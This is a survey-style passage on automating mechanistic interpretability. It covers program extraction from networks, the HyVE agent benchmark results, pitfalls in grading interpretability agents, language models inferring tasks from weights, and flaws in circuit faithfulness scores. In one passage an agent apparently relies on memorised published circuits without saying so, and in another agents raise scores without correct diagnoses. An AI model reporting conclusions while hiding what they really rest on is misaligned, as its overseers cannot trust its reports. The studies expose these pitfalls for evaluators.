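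For binary addition, the network's memory formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit, and MIPS recovered the textbook adder. Primozic's network added without carrying, probably because it received all the bits at once. This network received them one place at a time. Michaud and colleagues proved that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still fail on an input that moves its memory away from the four clusters.

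MIPS fails when noise blurs the clusters, because a few wrong integers are enough to spoil the search for a formula. It also fails when a network stores a continuous quantity. It did not solve the running maximum of a list of integers. ARC's researchers found a running maximum by hand in M16,10, but the inputs there are continuous, so clustering would not help.

### Simplifying a network before explaining it

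In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) also looked for the smallest network that could do a task, but they did the analysis themselves. AutoHebb networks keep learning after their initial training. Some weights stay fixed, and a signal the network produces controls how the others change after each trial.

One task is to learn a ranking from neighbouring items. The network chooses between A and B, or between B and C, and finds out each time whether it was right. It must then choose between items such as B and E, which it has never seen together. The researchers' procedure had four steps:

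1. Retrain the network with fewer and fewer parts to find the simplest version that still does the task.
2. Record how its weights and activations depend on the items, the choices and the feedback.
3. Replace parts with idealised versions that preserve the performance.
4. Work out how the changing weights affect the output, and simplify the result into an explicit algorithm.

The simplest network had no hidden layer. Its fixed weights for the first item were roughly the negatives of those for the second, so it was subtracting one item from the other. The researchers idealised these weights to +1 and −1. The learning signal depended mainly on whether the choice was right, so they set it to zero after a correct choice and to a constant after a mistake.

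The resulting algorithm gives each item a number and chooses the item with the higher one. After a mistake, it moves both numbers by an amount proportional to their difference. Suppose A should rank above B, but A's number is 1 and B's is 3. If each moves by three quarters of the difference, A rises to 2.5 and B falls to 1.5, which puts them in the right order. The algorithm can also rank items that never appeared together, because if B's number is higher than C's and C's is higher than D's, B's must be higher than D's.

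Simplifying a network first can remove part of the mechanism that researchers want to explain. Larger AutoHebb networks could join two rankings after seeing a single pair that linked them, although they had not been trained to do so. This seemed to require a hidden layer with its own changing weights, which the simplest network lacks, so that network's algorithm does not fully explain the larger ones. Before simplifying, an investigator should list the behaviours that the smaller network must keep, including any that training did not target.

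### Agents that propose and test explanations

Language-model agents can now attempt the cycle of observing, guessing and testing. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes one called HyVE, which explains a network one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes what it does, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes it, the agent makes a new proposal, up to a limit of three. The researchers supply the circuit, meaning the set of components that carries out the task, so HyVE doesn't have to find it.

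They tested HyVE on AgenticInterpBench, which contains 84 small transformers with known algorithms and explanations of 163 components. The transformers come from an earlier project that compiled short programs into networks and then retrained them to make the weights look more natural. For each component, the agent had to choose one of five labels and write a description. It also had to state the task of the whole network. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models:

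| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Marks for the description | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Correct statement of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest part. Of the 163 components, 72 have the same label, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44 per cent of the time. The descriptions are a better test, and the best agent scored only 59 per cent on them. Newer models would probably score higher, but the failures are still informative.

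In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models almost always made proposals that fitted their observations, but their tests were often incomplete. In a network that flags spam words, for example, one agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier words. The agent planned to test this by replacing the component's activations and switching off one of its neurons. These interventions could show that the component matters, but not that it uses earlier words. A targeted test would keep the current word and change the ones before it.

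An agent can also state the task correctly without learning anything about the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and identified the function from the example inputs and outputs, without finding the algorithm.

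The researchers also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the artificial networks, but here its descriptions often presented activity that accompanies the answer as activity that causes it. This is a single small case, but it suggests that a good score on compiled programs may not predict a good score on ordinary language models.

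### Published answers as an answer key

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) graded an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 by comparing its explanations of six circuits in ordinary language models with published ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

Memory may be part of the reason. The model could list the components of a well-known GPT-2 circuit and their roles when asked, without seeing any data. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the circuit.

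To test how much the answers depended on evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results for that circuit with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results exceeded 70 per cent of the mixture, and then it dropped substantially. The drop shows that the model was using the evidence. The stable accuracy before the drop is harder to interpret, because the model could have been relying on memory or detected the real pattern through the noise.

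Published explanations can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head. In 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time, so an agent scored against this label would lose marks for correctly rejecting it.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't require a known correct answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score groupings of heads on a scale from −1 to 1. Experts' published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random ones between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. So even in the experts' groupings, heads in the same group are only loosely interchangeable. The check also doesn't use the groups' descriptions, so it can't show whether they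 are correct.

### Language models given only the weights

All these agents could run the network or see results from running it. Two studies in November 2026 tested what language models can work out from the weights alone. Both studies followed a report by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play.

Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, gave three models the weights of networks that classify EEG recordings of brain activity, with 2,730 weights per network. The models had to pick each network's task from six candidates, such as telling open eyes from closed ones, so guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. None could do so reliably. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 22 per cent of runs when also given the electrode names, and in none without them. GLM-5.3 reached 33 per cent with the names, but scored 29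 per cent on control networks that had no real task to find. Opus usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and then chose the task that dataset is best known for.

Opus could nevertheless write a working EEG network from scratch. It set all 2,730 weights using recordings from five people, and the network was 83 per cent accurate on new people, about the same as a network trained in the ordinary way on 30 people. A model can therefore build a replica without being able to interpret the network it is meant to explain.

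Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Opus correctly identified the dataset as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, citing a real pattern in the weights. The signs of the output weights separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six. In the usual numbering, those four are vehicles and the rest are animals.

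Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus still found the group, but it named the members by the usual numbering and mistook the aeroplane output for a bird. After Ahmed shuffled the values within each table of weights, Opus's best guess was still CIFAR-10. It also gave that answer for networks trained on pictures of fast food.

Most of these results come from single runs, but renumbering the outputs is an excellent control for any automated explanation. It leaves the computation unchanged, so an explanation based on the weights should describe each output the same way in its new position. The results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier report. As Ahmed points out, the prompt for the game-playing network stated what each input channel represented, which gave the model a starting point for interpreting the weights.

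### What changes when the model can run experiments

Models did much better when they could also run the network. Varam and colleagues trained networks to detect heart attacks in ECG recordings that contained a misleading clue. One such clue was mains hum, present in 98 per cent of the heart-attack recordings and 2 per cent of the others. They told the models that the network performed worse at a second hospital and that relying on anything other than the heart would be a defect. The models could run the network 30 times, including on signals they designed themselves.

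Opus and GLM-5.3 identified all three hidden clues, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified two. They then edited the weights to remove the network's reliance on each clue. Before the edits, each clue alone changed 75 to 91 per cent of the network's heart-attack predictions. After Opus's edits, it changed at most 2 per cent. This is strong evidence for Opus's diagnoses, because each edit had the effect its diagnosis predicted.

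A general improvement in accuracy is much weaker evidence. In another experiment, the researchers secretly swapped the two outputs of an EEG network or exchanged its left and right electrodes. Opus recovered the lost accuracy when it could check its edits against a score, but no model named either fault in more than 17 per cent of runs. Edits could therefore raise the score without a correct diagnosis of the fault. Before measuring the result of an edit, an investigator should write down what it ought to change and what it ought to leave unchanged.

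### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Other tools automate an earlier step, the choice of which components and connections belong to a circuit. They usually replace all signals from outside a candidate circuit and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely its output still matches the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of equal size is also the better one. On most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts.

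Researchers compared circuits that four automated tools had found in pretrained language models. Choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score meant choosing the worse one in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the tool. Most of these errors were small, since the chosen circuit scored only about one or two percentage points lower on average.

The faithfulness score and the test will inevitably disagree in some cases, because faithfulness compares probabilities while the test counts answers. Suppose the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent. A circuit that gives them 49 and 51 per cent is almost perfectly faithful but produces the wrong answer. One that gives them 90 and 10 per cent produces the right answer but gets a much worse faithfulness score.

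The choice of replacement signals can have a larger effect. The researchers also made circuits by altering published ones, including one for comparing years. When they used signals from other prompts as replacements, the worse altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4 per cent of pairs. When they used zeros, this happened in 53.4 per cent of pairs, and the higher-scoring circuit was worse by more than 25 percentage points on average. Zeros can give the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive.

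To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 of the errors and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, on new prompts as well. They tried up to 50 restorations for each case and counted the case as a success if any one worked. The result shows that unnatural inputs can cause these errors, but not what share of all errors they cause.

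Investigators should therefore repeat each ablation with several kinds of replacement. If the preferred explanation changes with the replacement, they also need to explain the inputs from outside the circuit. Even if a circuit passes every version of the test, the results would not establish which algorithm it runs, because one circuit can match several.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

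In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) studied a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit, so they could compare recovered mechanisms with the true one. The fish watches moving stripes, and the circuit turns what it sees into swimming movements. The researchers tried to predict the activity of 36 units in this circuit.

Leaving out an input made the true circuit look wrong. Without the stripes as visual input, it predicted the activity less well than a simple average of recent activity did. The circuit's activity died away, while the average stayed close to the level that the stripes had maintained.

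They then had a language model write and revise programs that predict the activity, this time with the visual input. The search used three patterns of motion, and the researchers held back a fourth. The best program's errors on new data from the first three patterns were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods. Its predictions were far worse on the fourth pattern.

In the true circuit, one group of units responds to signals from an earlier visual area, but the program largely ignored those signals and predicted the group's activity from its own past activity. This worked as long as the stimuli were familiar.

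In a second search, the researchers supplied a wiring diagram that showed which connections exist but not how strong they are. The best program made much better predictions for the fourth pattern than before. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in the effective connections was more than 30 times smaller. The researchers had also described the order of the layers and the role of the inputs, which left much less to discover.

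An artificial network's wiring and weights are always available, so there is no reason to accept a formula that fits the activations but contradicts the wiring or weights. Testing on the held-out pattern is also better than testing on a random sample of held-out examples, which would contain the same kinds of stimuli as the data used to fit the formula. In M2,2, for example, two of the four hidden weights matter only when the first number is negative. A formula fitted to positive first numbers could pass any number of further tests on positive ones and still be wrong about both weights.
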